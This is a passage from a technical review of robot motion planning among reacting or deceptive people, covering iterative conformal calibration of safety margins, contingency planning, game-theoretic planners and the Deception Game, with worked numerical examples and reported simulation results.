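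|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.96 |

With a product of 0.5, the margin is within 3 centimetres of the stable value after four rounds, but with a product of 1.2, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

Blending old and new margins can make the second case settle at 2 metres. If the new margin is 20% old value and 80% measured value, the distance from 2 metres shrinks by 24% a round instead of growing by 20%. But blending can't stop the growth if the errors are always in the same direction. Suppose a hesitant car confuses people, so that each extra metre of margin raises the measured value by 1.2 metres. Blending then only slows the growth, and the margin eventually becomes too large for the car to move.

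Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies only at the stable point. An engineer who stops after a few rounds has only come close to that point, so the guarantee does not cover the result.

### Too cautious with two vehicles, overconfident with three

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that start around a circle and drive to roughly opposite points, so their paths tend to cross in the middle. The circle is 10 vehicle lengths across for two vehicles and 15 for three. The other vehicles are run by controllers that predict and avoid each other, so the tests don't directly show how the method performs around human drivers or pedestrians.

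The one-time method used 1,000 recordings to train the predictor and another 1,000 to calibrate it. The repeated methods split the calibration recordings into four rounds of 250, and one of them also retrained the predictor in each round. The table gives the percentages of misses, collisions and successes over 200 test runs. A miss means a vehicle left its predicted region, and a success means the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

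| Method | Two vehicles (miss limit 15%) | Three vehicles (miss limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | – / 43.0 / 57.0 | – / 35.2 / 24.5 |
| Calibrated once | 0.3 / 0.0 / 90.5 | 40.4 / 2.3 / 88.5 |
| Recalibrated | 12.4 / 0.5 / 96.5 | 11.0 / 1.0 / 87.5 |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1 / 1.5 / 97.0 | 7.1 / 0.0 / 97.0 |

With two vehicles, calibrating once made the robot far too cautious. The calibration recordings came from a robot with no margin, which drove so close to the other vehicle that the two often swerved or collided. Once the robot had a margin, the other vehicle kept closer to its intended path and became easier to predict, so the margin was much larger than necessary. The robot never hit anything, but in 9.5% of runs it failed to arrive in time, sometimes because the vehicles had blocked each other.

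Recalibrating removed most of these failures and cut the average journey from 7.6 seconds to 6.7. It also brought back a few collisions, one in 200 runs without retraining and three in 200 with it. An engineer who cares much more about collisions than delays might reasonably prefer the overcautious robot.

With three vehicles, the same one-time procedure missed four times as often as the limit allowed. This shift from caution to overconfidence can't be attributed to the third vehicle alone, because Binny and Dixit also gave every vehicle a calibrated margin, whereas only the robot had one in the two-vehicle runs. All three vehicles changed their driving at once after calibration, so the recordings were a poor guide to what followed.

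Retraining made the biggest difference. It brought misses within the limit and raised the success rate by 8.5 points over one-time calibration, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative improvement of 9.6%. Recalibration without retraining reduced misses to 11.0%, slightly over the limit, but the robot took longer and succeeded a little less often than with one-time calibration.

That version also had an unstable fixed point. Its margins met the stopping rule in the fourth round, but when Binny and Dixit kept going, the margins began to swing again. The swings were larger when each update blended in less of the old value, which looks like the overshooting in the worked example. The second round had better results than the fourth, with 9.8% misses and 89.5% success. An engineer who picks the round with the best test results needs to test its margin again on new encounters, because picking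 it that way makes the original results too optimistic.

### Enlarging the margin before each change

The second remedy is meant to keep every round safe, including those before the margin settles. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a margin large enough to be safe and reduce it step by step. Before each change, they add an allowance for how far people's paths could shift in response to it.

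The allowance depends on a number κ. Suppose that one extra metre of margin changes the robot's speed by at most 0.3 metres per second, and that a speed change of 1 metre per second shifts people's paths by at most 2 metres. Then κ is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so changing the margin by 1 metre can move people by at most 60 centimetres. If *q* is the margin that the latest recordings call for, the new margin has to satisfy

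new margin ≥ *q* + κ · |new margin − old margin|

The new margin appears on both sides because a bigger change needs a bigger allowance. With *r* for the old margin, the smallest solution is

(*q* + κ*r*) / (1 + κ)  if *q* is at most *r*

(*q* − κ*r*) / (1 − κ)  if *q* is larger than *r*

In a test with simulated drones, the starting margin was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the margin calculated from the first recordings was only 1.31 metres. The new margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. This is the 1.31 metres from the recordings plus an allowance of 2.51 metres, which is 60% of the 4.18-metre reduction. Cutting the margin straight to 1.31 metres would assume that the other drones wouldn't react to a robot that suddenly flew much closer.

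When a margin is too small, the rule is designed to raise it above the value calculated from the recordings. If the robot uses a margin of 1 metre and the recordings give 1.2 metres, the new margin is (1.2 − 0.6)/0.4 = 1.5 metres.

#### Conditions on the guarantee

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each new margin meets the risk limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that calibration fails. The starting margin must already be safe, and the planner must find a path that respects each new margin. Each round also needs enough data. With the 10% risk limit and 5% δ used in their tests, fewer than 150 recordings can't produce a valid margin. With 1,000 recordings, the engineer uses the 939th smallest error instead of roughly the 900th.

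The 5% applies to each update separately. To keep the total to 5% over 19 updates, the engineer would have to divide δ by 19, as in the Bonferroni correction, and use the 955th smallest of 1,000 errors.

The convergence proof requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover the drone test. The strict limit comes from the formula for increasing the margin, and the same proof works for any κ below 1 as long as the margin only shrinks.

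Finding κ is harder. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for how far people's paths can shift, but it adds up the possible effects of every time step and lets earlier deviations grow. If a deviation in someone's path can grow by 10% per step, the sum over 50 steps is 1,164, compared with 50 if deviations don't grow. A bound that large would make the robot useless. The team suggest estimating the sensitivities from data instead, by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest response. The engineer then has to increase δ by the chance that this estimate is too low.

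#### Results with a pedestrian and with drones

In the pedestrian test, a simulated person walks at 0.5 metres per second and moves away from the car as it approaches. This reaction adds a velocity away from the car of 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, and 0.1 metres per second at 3 metres. The team deliberately used a predictor that ignores the reaction. With 1,000 recordings per round and a 10% risk limit, the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres, while path coverage and safety stayed at the 90% target.

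Plain recalibration, which adopts each measured margin without an allowance, did much worse in the early rounds, when the pedestrian almost always left the predicted region. Coverage recovered only when the margin settled. Two methods that never updated their measurements used margins of about 0.54 metres and also lost nearly all their coverage.

These are prediction failures, and the text doesn't report collisions for them. The simulated pedestrian only steps away from the car, so leaving the predicted region often made the encounter safer. A real pedestrian may also step towards the car's path.

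In the drone test, one robot flew among five others, with 200 recordings per round. Over five rounds, its margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre and its score for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.7, while path coverage stayed above 90%. No method caused a collision, even without an allowance, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions with each other and hardly changed their flight when the robot's margin changed. The test shows that the method can reduce an excessive margin without losing coverage, but it can't show whether the allowance prevents crashes.

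### Rehearsing the encounter in simulation

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, run the whole cycle on the robot's computer before the robot moves. Their method and Binny and Dixit's iterative conformal prediction are both often shortened to ICP, but they work on very different timescales.

The robot predicts where everyone will walk and plans a path with no safety margin. It then simulates the crowd several times, with each simulated person reacting to that path. It uses the prediction errors in these simulations to set a margin and plans again. It can repeat this up to ten times, and then it carries out the first 0.25 to 1.25 seconds of the plan before starting over. The margin therefore grows when the robot is about to pass close to people and shrinks when it has space.

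Huang and colleagues compared this with a margin calibrated in advance on simulated people walking without a robot. In 100 runs with ten people, the share of 1.25-second predictions that stayed within the margin throughout rose from 85% to 93% with recalibration. The average journey took 11.1 seconds instead of 11.4, and the robot succeeded in 98 runs instead of 99.

The higher coverage can't all be credited to modelling people's reactions. The comparison method used one fixed margin for the whole journey, while the new method recalculated the margin for each situation. Recalculating would probably help even if people ignored the robot. Both methods also achieved coverage well above the 75% they were designed for.

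A more basic problem is that the same crowd model, with some added randomness, generated both the rehearsals and the tests. This may be why a single rehearsal round worked about as well as ten and two simulations per round were enough. Huang and colleagues expect to need more rounds with real crowds, which won't follow the model. But more rounds won't correct a simulator in which people react the wrong way.

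The safety theorem doesn't help at these settings either. Its upper bound on the chance of a collision adds up a 5% risk for each of ten people at each of five time steps, which gives 250%. Guaranteeing 85% safety would require lowering each individual risk to 0.3%. The proof also treats every person's error in every stretch of simulation as a separate case, although people in one crowd influence each other. Scoring each simulated scene by its worst error would avoid both problems but would require many more simulations.

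### When a small change tips a decision

All these methods work best if a small change in the robot's behavior causes a small change in people's behavior, and the two convergence proofs require this. The assumption is plausible for someone who walks a little further to one side when a car comes a little closer, but not for someone deciding whether to cross the road.

Suppose a predictor always expects a pedestrian to cross. If the car's margin is below 1.5 metres, the car approaches quickly and the pedestrian waits at the kerb, 3 metres from the predicted position. If the margin is larger, the car slows down and the pedestrian crosses, within half a metre of the prediction. A car with a small margin therefore measures an error of 3 metres and adopts a margin of 3 metres. The pedestrian now crosses, so the car measures an error of half a metre and returns to a small margin. The cycle repeats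 forever because no margin leads to a measured error equal to that margin. There is therefore no stable point, and a guarantee that holds at the stable point does not apply.

In a real crowd, the tipping point would vary from person to person, so the share who wait would change gradually with the margin. The measured margin can still jump. With a 10% risk limit, it is half a metre when 9.5% of people wait and 3 metres when 10.5% do. That change of one person in a hundred moves the average path by only 2.5 centimetres but the measured margin by 2.5 metres. The calibration's sensitivity is therefore 100 in this case, whereas Binny and Dixit argue that it is at most 1 under mild assumptions.

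Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues rely on a bound on how far any person's path can shift. Someone who switches from waiting to crossing exceeds any reasonable bound, so the method no longer accounts for the shift. If 5% of people switch after an update, coverage in that round could fall from 90% to 85%.

The robot's behavior can also change abruptly. A planner that has to keep out of a circle around a person can pass on the left or the right, and a slightly larger margin may move it from one side to the other. Binny and Dixit justify their assumption for planners without such abrupt switches, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive theirs for convex planning problems with a single best solution. The requirement to keep out of a circle isn't convex, because the straight line between two safe positions can pass through the person.

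#### Counting people instead of measuring distances

An engineer can deal with sudden switches by measuring how many people change, instead of how far they move. Mahrous and Di Pietro do this with total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event, and show that coverage falls by at most this distance. If at most 5% of people change their behaviour, an engineer who wants 85% coverage can calibrate for 90%, however far those people move.

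This measure has the opposite weakness. If everyone walks 1 centimetre further to the left, the total variation distance can be close to 1, although the robot barely needs to adjust. Using both measures makes sense, with an allowance in metres for people who shift a little and an allowance in percentage points for those who switch.

Counting is also the better fit for a robot that asks questions. When an engineer changes RCIP's confidence threshold, the robot does exactly what it did before in most encounters. In a few, it asks where it used to drive on, or drives on where it used to ask, rather than driving slightly differently. If people react only to what the robot does in front of them, the encounters where its behavior didn't change stay the same.

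This suggests a test that does not appear in any of these papers. The engineer takes 400 recorded encounters from the robot's use, replays them with the new threshold, and counts an error wherever the robot would have missed the right action or behaved differently from the recording. Suppose the robot behaves differently in 12 encounters and misses the right action in 20 others. The total of 32 errors is below the 41 that RCIP's test allows at a 15% risk level with one starting point, so the engineer can adopt the new threshold. A large change would fail the test, and the engineer would have to make it in several steps, with new recordings after each.

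The test doesn't cover people who learn about the robot over weeks. If regular visitors find out that it now asks fewer questions, they may behave differently even in encounters where the robot does nothing new, and only new recordings will show whether they do. A robot can also respond on the spot to unexpected behaviour. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024), the robot widens its margins when another vehicle departs from what the predictor has learned.

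### Who bears the risk in the early rounds

Repeated calibration requires collecting data from encounters with the robot while its margin is still wrong. In Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle simulation without retraining, the collision rate was 42.5% at the start, 0% in round one, 6.5% in round two, 2.5% in round three and 0.5% at the end. At those rates, collecting four batches of 250 recordings would involve about 129 collisions. These are harmless in a simulation, but in a car park the car would hit people who happened to be there in the early rounds, and later visitors would get the benefit of its improved calibration.

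Most of these collisions come from starting with no margin, which no engineer would do around real people. The 6.5% collision rate in round two is more worrying, because it followed a round without any collisions. The recordings from the cautious robot made the other vehicle look easy to predict, so the new margin was too small. A good safety record in one round is therefore poor evidence that a less cautious robot will be safe in the next.

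Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues protect the early participants better because every round has to meet the same risk limit, but the robot starts out slow and someone has to know a safe starting margin. Huang and colleagues expose nobody during the rehearsals, but the robot's margin around real people then depends on how realistic the simulated crowd was.

For a robot that can ask questions, a safe starting point is easy to find. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, begin with a setting so cautious that it causes no errors and relax it in rounds. They tested this on predicting credit defaults, but the same procedure would suit RCIP, where the cautious setting is a threshold of zero, at which the robot asks about every action. Before relaxing the threshold, the engineer adds three numbers:

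errors at the new setting in the latest recordings + allowance for sampling error + allowance for people's reactions

The total has to stay within the risk limit. With a limit of 15%, a sampling allowance of 4 points and up to 5 points added by people's reactions, the recordings may show at most 6% errors at the new setting. The engineer has to supply the allowance for reactions, as with κ, and Li and colleagues suggest choosing it from knowledge of the problem. They prove that if this allowance is large enough, then with high probability every round stays within the limit.

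The people in the early rounds now put up with unnecessary questions instead of collisions. Each answer tells the engineer what the person intended. As the robot asks less, it collects fewer answers, so the engineer needs another way to find out what people intended when the robot drove on without asking.

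## Planning around people who compete, obstruct or deceive

The pedestrians in the car park changed their behaviour because the car changed its own, but none of them wanted the car to fail. Other people may want a robot to fail, or may want something that they and the robot can't both have.

In the hallway test, an indifferent driver would take whichever hallway suits them and ignore the robot's task. A competing driver would want to get through the third hallway before the robot does, but would dislike a collision as much as anyone. An obstructing driver would want the robot to get stuck, and would head for whichever hallway the robot chose. A deceptive driver would want the robot to believe something false, usually to compete or obstruct. For example, a driver who means to block the third hallway might say "the second" to lure the robot into the third.

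People are often indifferent to robots. On the Sydney campus, a robot that needed help got it about once for every 455 people who walked past. Brščić and colleagues reported in 2015 that children in a shopping mall persistently got in a robot's way. The team gave the robot a model that predicted when children were likely to obstruct it, so that it could leave first.

The case for competition rests more on incentives. Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians will exploit self-driving cars because the cars are cautious. Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian 20 seconds, and the pedestrian considers being hit 10 million times worse than losing that time. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 10 million. Few people would trust a human driver that much, but they might trust a car they know always stops. The argument doesn't show how many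 people would step out, since manners and traffic law also keep people at the kerb.

Extra caution by the robot therefore makes no difference to an indifferent person, encourages a competing one, and gives an obstructing one what they want.

### When the answer may be false

False answers cause failures beyond those that RCIP's calibration allows for. If the robot asks at most one question per encounter and a share *f* of the answers are false, then

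failure rate ≤ miscoverage + help rate × *f*

If miscoverage is 15%, the help rate is 27%, as in the hallway test, and one answer in five is false, the limit is 0.15 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 20.4%.

An engineer could try to get back to 15% by calibrating for 9.6% miscoverage. Using the Hoeffding term, the robot would then be allowed 21 errors in 400 scenarios instead of 39. But a stricter limit requires a lower threshold, which leads to more questions and therefore more false answers. If the help rate rises to 40%, false answers alone can cause failures in 8% of encounters. At a threshold of zero, which is a safe starting point with honest people, the robot asks every time and can fail in 20% of encounters.

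Treating the help rate as fixed also makes the formula understate how dangerous liars can be, because a driver who wants to be asked can steer between two hallways until the robot asks. Suppose 20% of drivers do this and then always lie, while the rest are honest. The robot could fail with all of the liars and 15% of the others, or 32% of encounters.

The robot can treat an answer as evidence instead of as the truth. If it assigns a probability of 58% to the second hallway and 42% to the fourth, and people answer truthfully 80% of the time, hearing "the second" raises the probability of the second hallway to 85%. If an engineer calibrates on recordings that contain false answers, the guarantee is valid for people who lie as often, and in the same situations, as the people in the recordings. A driver who knows how the robot uses answers can choose to lie only when it matters. The robot then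 learns nothing from asking and needs a plan that works without an answer.

### Keeping a safe first move

In contingency planning, the robot plans a first segment that is acceptable whatever the other people intend, followed by a separate plan for each possible intent. These plans must all share the first segment because the robot can follow only one course of action until the *branching time*, when it expects to know the true intent and then chooses the matching plan.

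Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *RACP*, developed a planner of this kind for self-driving cars. It looks for the plans with the lowest value of

cost of the first segment + Σ *p*(λ) × cost of the later plan for intent λ

where *p*(λ) is the robot's current belief in intent λ. A likely intent therefore has more influence on the first segment. If the other driver will probably stay in their lane, the car speeds up a little, but it keeps a plan for slowing down and steering away in case the driver changes lanes.

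The planner generates many possible first segments and rejects those that are too risky under the predictions for all intents together. From the end of each remaining segment, it generates plans for each intent and keeps the best acceptable one for that intent. The car drives the first part of the best combination, updates its beliefs from the other vehicles' movements and plans again. With several other vehicles, the planner does this for every combination of their intents.

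The branching time determines how long the car can keep its speed and still be able to stop for the other driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. With a branching time of 2.4 seconds, it travels another 24 metres before the other driver's intent is expected to be clear. It can therefore keep its speed only while the possible collision point is at least 36.5 metres away. A shorter branching time lets it keep its speed for longer, but leaves less room to stop if the other driver's intent is still unclear.

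Mustafa and colleagues found this trade-off in a simulated T-junction with two other vehicles, each with two possible intents. With a planning horizon of 5 seconds, shorter branching times made the car faster but riskier. When the branching time was 2 seconds or less, the car sometimes found no plan within its risk limit and had to take the least risky one. If the branching time equals the whole horizon, the car has a single plan for all intents.

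A fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds worked almost as well as one set by a program that knew the drivers' true intents. The planner was more efficient than one that looked for a single plan to cover every intent, and it avoided the collisions that occurred when a planner considered only the most likely intent. It did this partly by braking later, so it also braked harder and stopped closer to other vehicles. In a separate overtaking test with 30 starting positions, the single-plan robot never managed to change lanes.

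Mustafa and colleagues set the risk limit at 5%, where risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which depends on the vehicles' masses and relative speed. By their formula, two equally heavy cars closing at 10 metres per second have a severity of 5, so the 5% limit allows a collision probability of 1%, before a further discount for events later in the plan. The limit is therefore not directly comparable with RCIP's 15%, which also differs in that it applies to whole encounters.

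With this planner, a driver who stays ambiguous mostly slows the car down, because the car keeps the option to brake each time it replans. A driver who gives convincing false signals is more dangerous. As the T-junction encounter went on, the car's belief in two of the four combinations of intents fell so low that they no longer affected its plan. The simulated drivers weren't trying to mislead the car, but a driver who was could first make their true intent seem unlikely, then reveal it once the car had stopped allowing for it.

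### Giving each person their own objective

Contingency planning starts with predictions of what other people will do, whereas a game-theoretic planner uses what they want to work out how they would respond to the robot. The game-theoretic approach suits competition, where each side's best move depends on the other's.

Suppose a robot and a person arrive together at a doorway that only one can use at a time. The table gives the robot's cost first, then the person's.

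| | Person goes | Person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 100 / 100 | 0 / 5 |
| Robot waits | 5 / 0 | 10 / 10 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans in which nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. This game has two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. In one, the robot goes and the person waits, and in the other they swap roles. Solving the game therefore doesn't tell the robot whether to go or wait.

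Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, had a simulated robot infer from people's movements which equilibrium they were heading for. This improved the robot's predictions, and adopting the same equilibrium led to better outcomes for everyone. If a person is competing with the robot, however, adopting their equilibrium may mean always letting them go first.

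#### Adding hidden intents

Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues combined games with contingency planning in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023). The robot considers several hypotheses θ about what the other people want, with a belief *b*(θ) in each. Under each hypothesis, every person minimises their own cost. The robot minimises its average cost

Σ *b*(θ) × robot's cost under θ

and, as *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) sets out in its formal definition, the robot's control inputs must be the same under every hypothesis until the branching time. An equilibrium of this larger game consists of a plan for the robot with one branch per hypothesis, and a plan for each person under each hypothesis, such that nobody gains by changing only their own.

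Suppose there is a 30% chance that the person at the doorway is in such a hurry that their cost of waiting is 150. In that case, they will go whatever the robot does. Otherwise, their costs are those in the table, and they will wait if the robot goes. If the robot has to decide at once, going has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and waiting has a cost of 5, so it does better to wait.

The robot could instead creep forward for a second, at a cost of 1, and learn whether the person is in a hurry. It then waits for a hurried person and goes ahead of a patient one, so its average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. Nobody can do better by changing only their own plan, because a hurried person prefers to go, a patient person prefers waiting to a collision, and the robot chooses its best reply to each.

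This equilibrium depends on the robot learning the truth by the branching time. A patient person can make the robot wait by walking fast for a second, as if in a hurry, which reduces their own cost from 5 to 0. If every patient person does this, the robot's cost rises to 6, so it should have waited from the start. The contingency game leaves out this option because it assumes that uncertainty will disappear by the branching time, even if someone gains by prolonging it. It therefore describes people who compete openly much better than people who bluff.

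#### Why more people make the game harder

Each joint intent is now a hypothesis that needs a separate plan for the robot and for each person. The 125 joint intents of three people in the hallways require 500 plans, and with six people the number rises to 109,375. Merging hypotheses that call for the same robot action helps less here, because the robot has to work out everyone's best reply before it knows which hypotheses it can merge.

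Each plan also has to be the best reply to all the others, whereas an ordinary planner minimizes a single cost function. Changing one plan can make several others wrong, so solving for each person in turn may cycle through the same plans without reaching a solution. The number of equilibria can also grow with the number of people. A robot and three people can pass through a doorway in 24 different orders, and with six people there are 5,040. If no one gains by pushing ahead of their turn, each order may be an equilibrium.

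*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) simplifies the contingency game by treating it as a *potential game*. In such a game, when only one person changes plan, a single shared function changes by exactly as much as that person's own cost. The robot can then find an equilibrium by minimising that function. This works, for example, if two people who come too close to each other both receive the same penalty. It doesn't generally work for a person who is obstructing the robot, because a delay raises the robot's cost and lowers that person's.

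### Treating the robot's belief as a target

In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that people will reveal themselves in time. They treat the robot's belief, like the opponent's physical position, as part of the situation that the opponent can change.

In the main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road. The car doesn't know whether the person is on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter. A pedestrian can move in either direction at 2 metres per second, while a Segway rider can move in only one of those directions, at up to 8 metres per second. A rider who moves slowly can therefore look like a pedestrian and then suddenly accelerate.

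If the car always allows for both types, it has to leave a lot of room. Hu and colleagues let it ignore a type whenever its belief in that type is below a threshold ε. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the car starts with a 30% belief that the person is on a Segway. It then detects a movement that is twice as likely from a pedestrian. Its belief in the Segway falls to 3/(3 + 14), or about 18%, so it stops allowing for Segway speeds. If later movements bring the belief back above 20%, it allows for them again.

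This relies on the inference hypothesis, which says that whatever the person does next, the car must already give at least ε probability to some type that could do it. In the example, a Segway rider can hide by moving slowly, but can't reach Segway speeds until the car again considers a Segway reasonably likely. If ε is zero, the car always allows for every type.

#### The game and its solution

The state of the game, *z*, contains the positions and speeds of both sides and the robot's current belief. The robot chooses an action *u*. The opponent then chooses the worst action *v* that the inference hypothesis permits. These actions determine the next state, including the robot's next belief. The value of a state is

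*V*(*z*) = min{*g*(*z*), max{ℓ(*z*), max over *u* of min over *v* of *V*(next state)}}

Here *g* is negative if the robot has crashed or left the road, and ℓ is zero or more if it has reached its target. The inner part gives the best result the robot can guarantee from the next step on. The outer minimum ensures that a later success can't make up for an earlier crash. If *V*(*z*) is zero or more, the robot has a strategy that reaches the target safely against every permitted opponent. The full version also covers limited disturbances and sensor noise.

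The opponent may use an action to move closer, to mislead the car, or both. The car can also choose actions that force the opponent to reveal something. In one simulated run, the opponent alternated between movements that suited a pedestrian and movements that suited a Segway rider. When the car steered left, the opponent moved up to threaten it. A Segway rider couldn't have made that movement, so it revealed that the opponent was a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed in front.

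If a state has a negative value, the robot has no guaranteed way through. Someone who can move sideways as fast as the robot may be able to block every hallway it tries. Better prediction won't solve that, so the robot needs a fallback outside the game, such as leaving early, as the shopping-mall robot does.

#### Results against four kinds of simulated person

Hu and colleagues first tested a small version of the problem that they could solve accurately. In 1,000 runs where the inference hypothesis held, their robot never failed and took 4.7 seconds on average. A robot that considered only the most likely type took 4.5 seconds but failed in 11% of runs. One that always allowed for both types also never failed but took 6.3 seconds.

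The larger version had nine possible destinations for the person as well as the two types. The team couldn't solve it exactly, so they trained the robot and its opponent against each other by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs that ended in failure, then the percentage that the robot didn't complete within 10 seconds, which includes the failures.

| Simulated person | Most likely type only | Likely types | All types | Deception Game |
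|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person with a destination | 10.3 / 10.3 | 6.0 / 14.5 | 5.2 / 54.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Adversary who ignores the robot's belief | 5.2 / 5.2 | 1.5 / 2.3 | 7.4 / 81.2 | 1.0 / 1.5 |
| Deceiver within the inference hypothesis | 40.7 / 40.7 | 31.2 / 39.5 | 22.3 / 84.6 | 5.7 / 5.9 |
| Deceiver who breaks the hypothesis | 62.5 / 62.5 | 51.3 / 53.6 | 8.1 / 84.4 | 36.4 / 36.4 |

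The "likely types" robot is a contingency planner that permanently discards any type whose probability falls below the threshold. It did well against the adversary who ignored the robot's belief but failed in 31% of runs against the deceiver, so the deception causes much of the danger.

The Deception Game robot did much better against the same deceiver but still failed in 5.7% of runs. In theory, it should never fail from a safe starting state, but some starting states may not have been safe, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer applies when they approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. The robot that allowed for all types failed less often against the unrestricted deceiver than against the restricted one. An optimal opponent would never do worse with more freedom, so the opponents weren't optimal against every robot they faced, and a better-trained opponent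 might cause more failures.

In the last row, which matters most for an engineer, the deceiver could act in ways the robot treated as nearly impossible, and the Deception Game robot failed in more than a third of runs. An appendix shows one encounter in which it avoided such a person, but the table is a better guide than this single success. The robot initially put the probability that the person wouldn't cross at 92%. In the same encounter, the two planners that ignored unlikely possibilities both crashed, and the one that allowed for everything never got through.

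Hu and colleagues also ran examples with more than one vehicle. The robot treated the nearest vehicle as the opponent, while the other followed its predicted path. This approach wouldn't cover two people working together, one drawing the robot's attention while the other blocks its way.

### Getting people to reveal a goal through their actions

Misleading someone by moving, unlike lying in words, usually means losing time. A driver who heads for the second hallway to mislead the robot has to drive back to reach the fourth. If the detour takes 8 seconds and the deception gains only 5, a competing driver has no reason to try it, but an obstructing driver may not mind losing the time.

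In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot learn people's goals by watching what they do instead of asking them. The researchers look for *critical decision points*, states in which people with different goals would act differently. If a person has collected ingredients that suit both a salad and a stew, for example, the robot learns a lot about which dish they are making by seeing whether they put the kale in the bowl or the pan.

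The robot has a list of goals and a set of ways people might pursue each one. For each pair of goals, it measures how much the person's likely next actions differ, and adds up these differences. A state with a high enough total is a critical decision point. The robot then looks several moves ahead and chooses actions that help with its own task and bring the person to such a point.

The paper's general algorithm adds the disagreement between goals to a cost that the robot minimises, which would steer the robot away from informative states. For cooking, the paper uses cosine similarity, which is lower when beliefs differ more, so minimising it steers the robot towards informative states, as intended. Anyone implementing the method should therefore check the sign of this term.

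#### Cooking together

In the cooking test, a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which one. The robot looks four moves ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each move. It prefers actions that suit many dishes, such as fetching a spoon. This leaves the more specific steps to the person, who reveals the dish by taking them.

Ghose and colleagues simulated each recipe three times. A perfectly coordinated pair would have needed 18.7 steps on average. The table gives the number of extra steps for each robot.

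| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Choosing actions that should change the robot's belief most | 7.02 |
| Decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Inferring the dish without steering the person (Bayesian Delegation) | 11.0 |

The history matters because the same action can mean different things at different stages. Without it, the robot fetched combinations of things that no recipe used. The robot that aimed for the largest change in its belief often took very specific actions too early, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie.

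The new method typically first identified the dish within the first third of the recipe and made its last wrong guess around the middle. It also gave the robot an easy role by leaving the person to make the choices that distinguished one dish from another. The simulated cook always went along with this, made no mistakes and never changed dishes.

#### Hide-and-seek

In the competitive test, a robot seeker tries to catch a hider who follows one of several secret routes. If the hider sees the seeker, it makes a fixed evasive movement and then returns to its route. The seeker can use this by showing itself so that the hider escapes towards a critical decision point, then moving out of sight and watching which way the hider goes next.

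In four simulated environments, with 20 runs in each, the method caught the hider faster than a seeker that explored at random and one that simply approached the hider. The team also tested it on real robots, with five runs for each of six routes and a researcher steering the hider by remote control. In these tests, the method took 27 steps on average, the random seeker took 39 more, and the approaching seeker took 24 more. The approaching seeker kept driving the hider off its route, which made the route harder to identify.

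These results show that a robot can learn from someone who wants to hide their goal, but not that it can learn from someone who fakes one. The hider never changed its route to mislead the seeker, and it always reacted in the same way to being seen. A hider who understood the trick could take the wrong turn at the decision point and double back later. The seeker would then become confident in the wrong route sooner than if it had only watched.

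An engineer could still use decision points in RCIP. In the hallways, the robot might slow down early so that the other driver has to commit to a side first. But this changes how the encounter unfolds, so the engineer would need new calibration recordings. Someone would also have to decide when it is acceptable to manoeuvre a person into revealing a plan they would rather keep private.

### The cost to everyone else

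Most people a robot meets aren't trying to deceive it. If it plans for an adversary every time, it may become too timid to be useful to the cooperative majority, as in the freezing robot problem. In the simulations by Hu and colleagues, for example, the robot that allowed for every type failed to finish in time in 54.5% of its encounters with ordinary people. Timidity can also be unsafe. Chandra (2026), in *Towards Agents That Exhibit Human-Like Autonomy in Complex Environments*, summarises work on crossings without traffic signals, where a vehicle that sometimes asserted its right of way had fewer collisions and deadlocks than vehicles using earlier methods.

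The objection is much weaker against a robot that becomes less cautious as evidence comes in. Suppose 2% of people are deceivers who break the inference hypothesis and the rest are ordinary. By the table's figures, the Deception Game robot would fail in about 1.2% of encounters, while the robot that allows for all types would fail in 5.3% and leave 55% unfinished. The more cautious robot would fail less often only if more than about 14% of people were such deceivers. The cautious robot's 5.2% failure rate with ordinary people may partly reflect imperfect training, since it never failed in the smaller test. The evidence about delays is therefore firmer than the evidence about safety.

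#### Widening predictions only when someone stops fitting them

Fisac, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues developed *confidence-aware* models for the same purpose. With these models, the robot updates its estimate of β, the number from the cup-moving example, during the encounter. The estimate stays high and the predictions stay narrow until the person does something surprising. Then the estimate falls and the robot allows for more possibilities.

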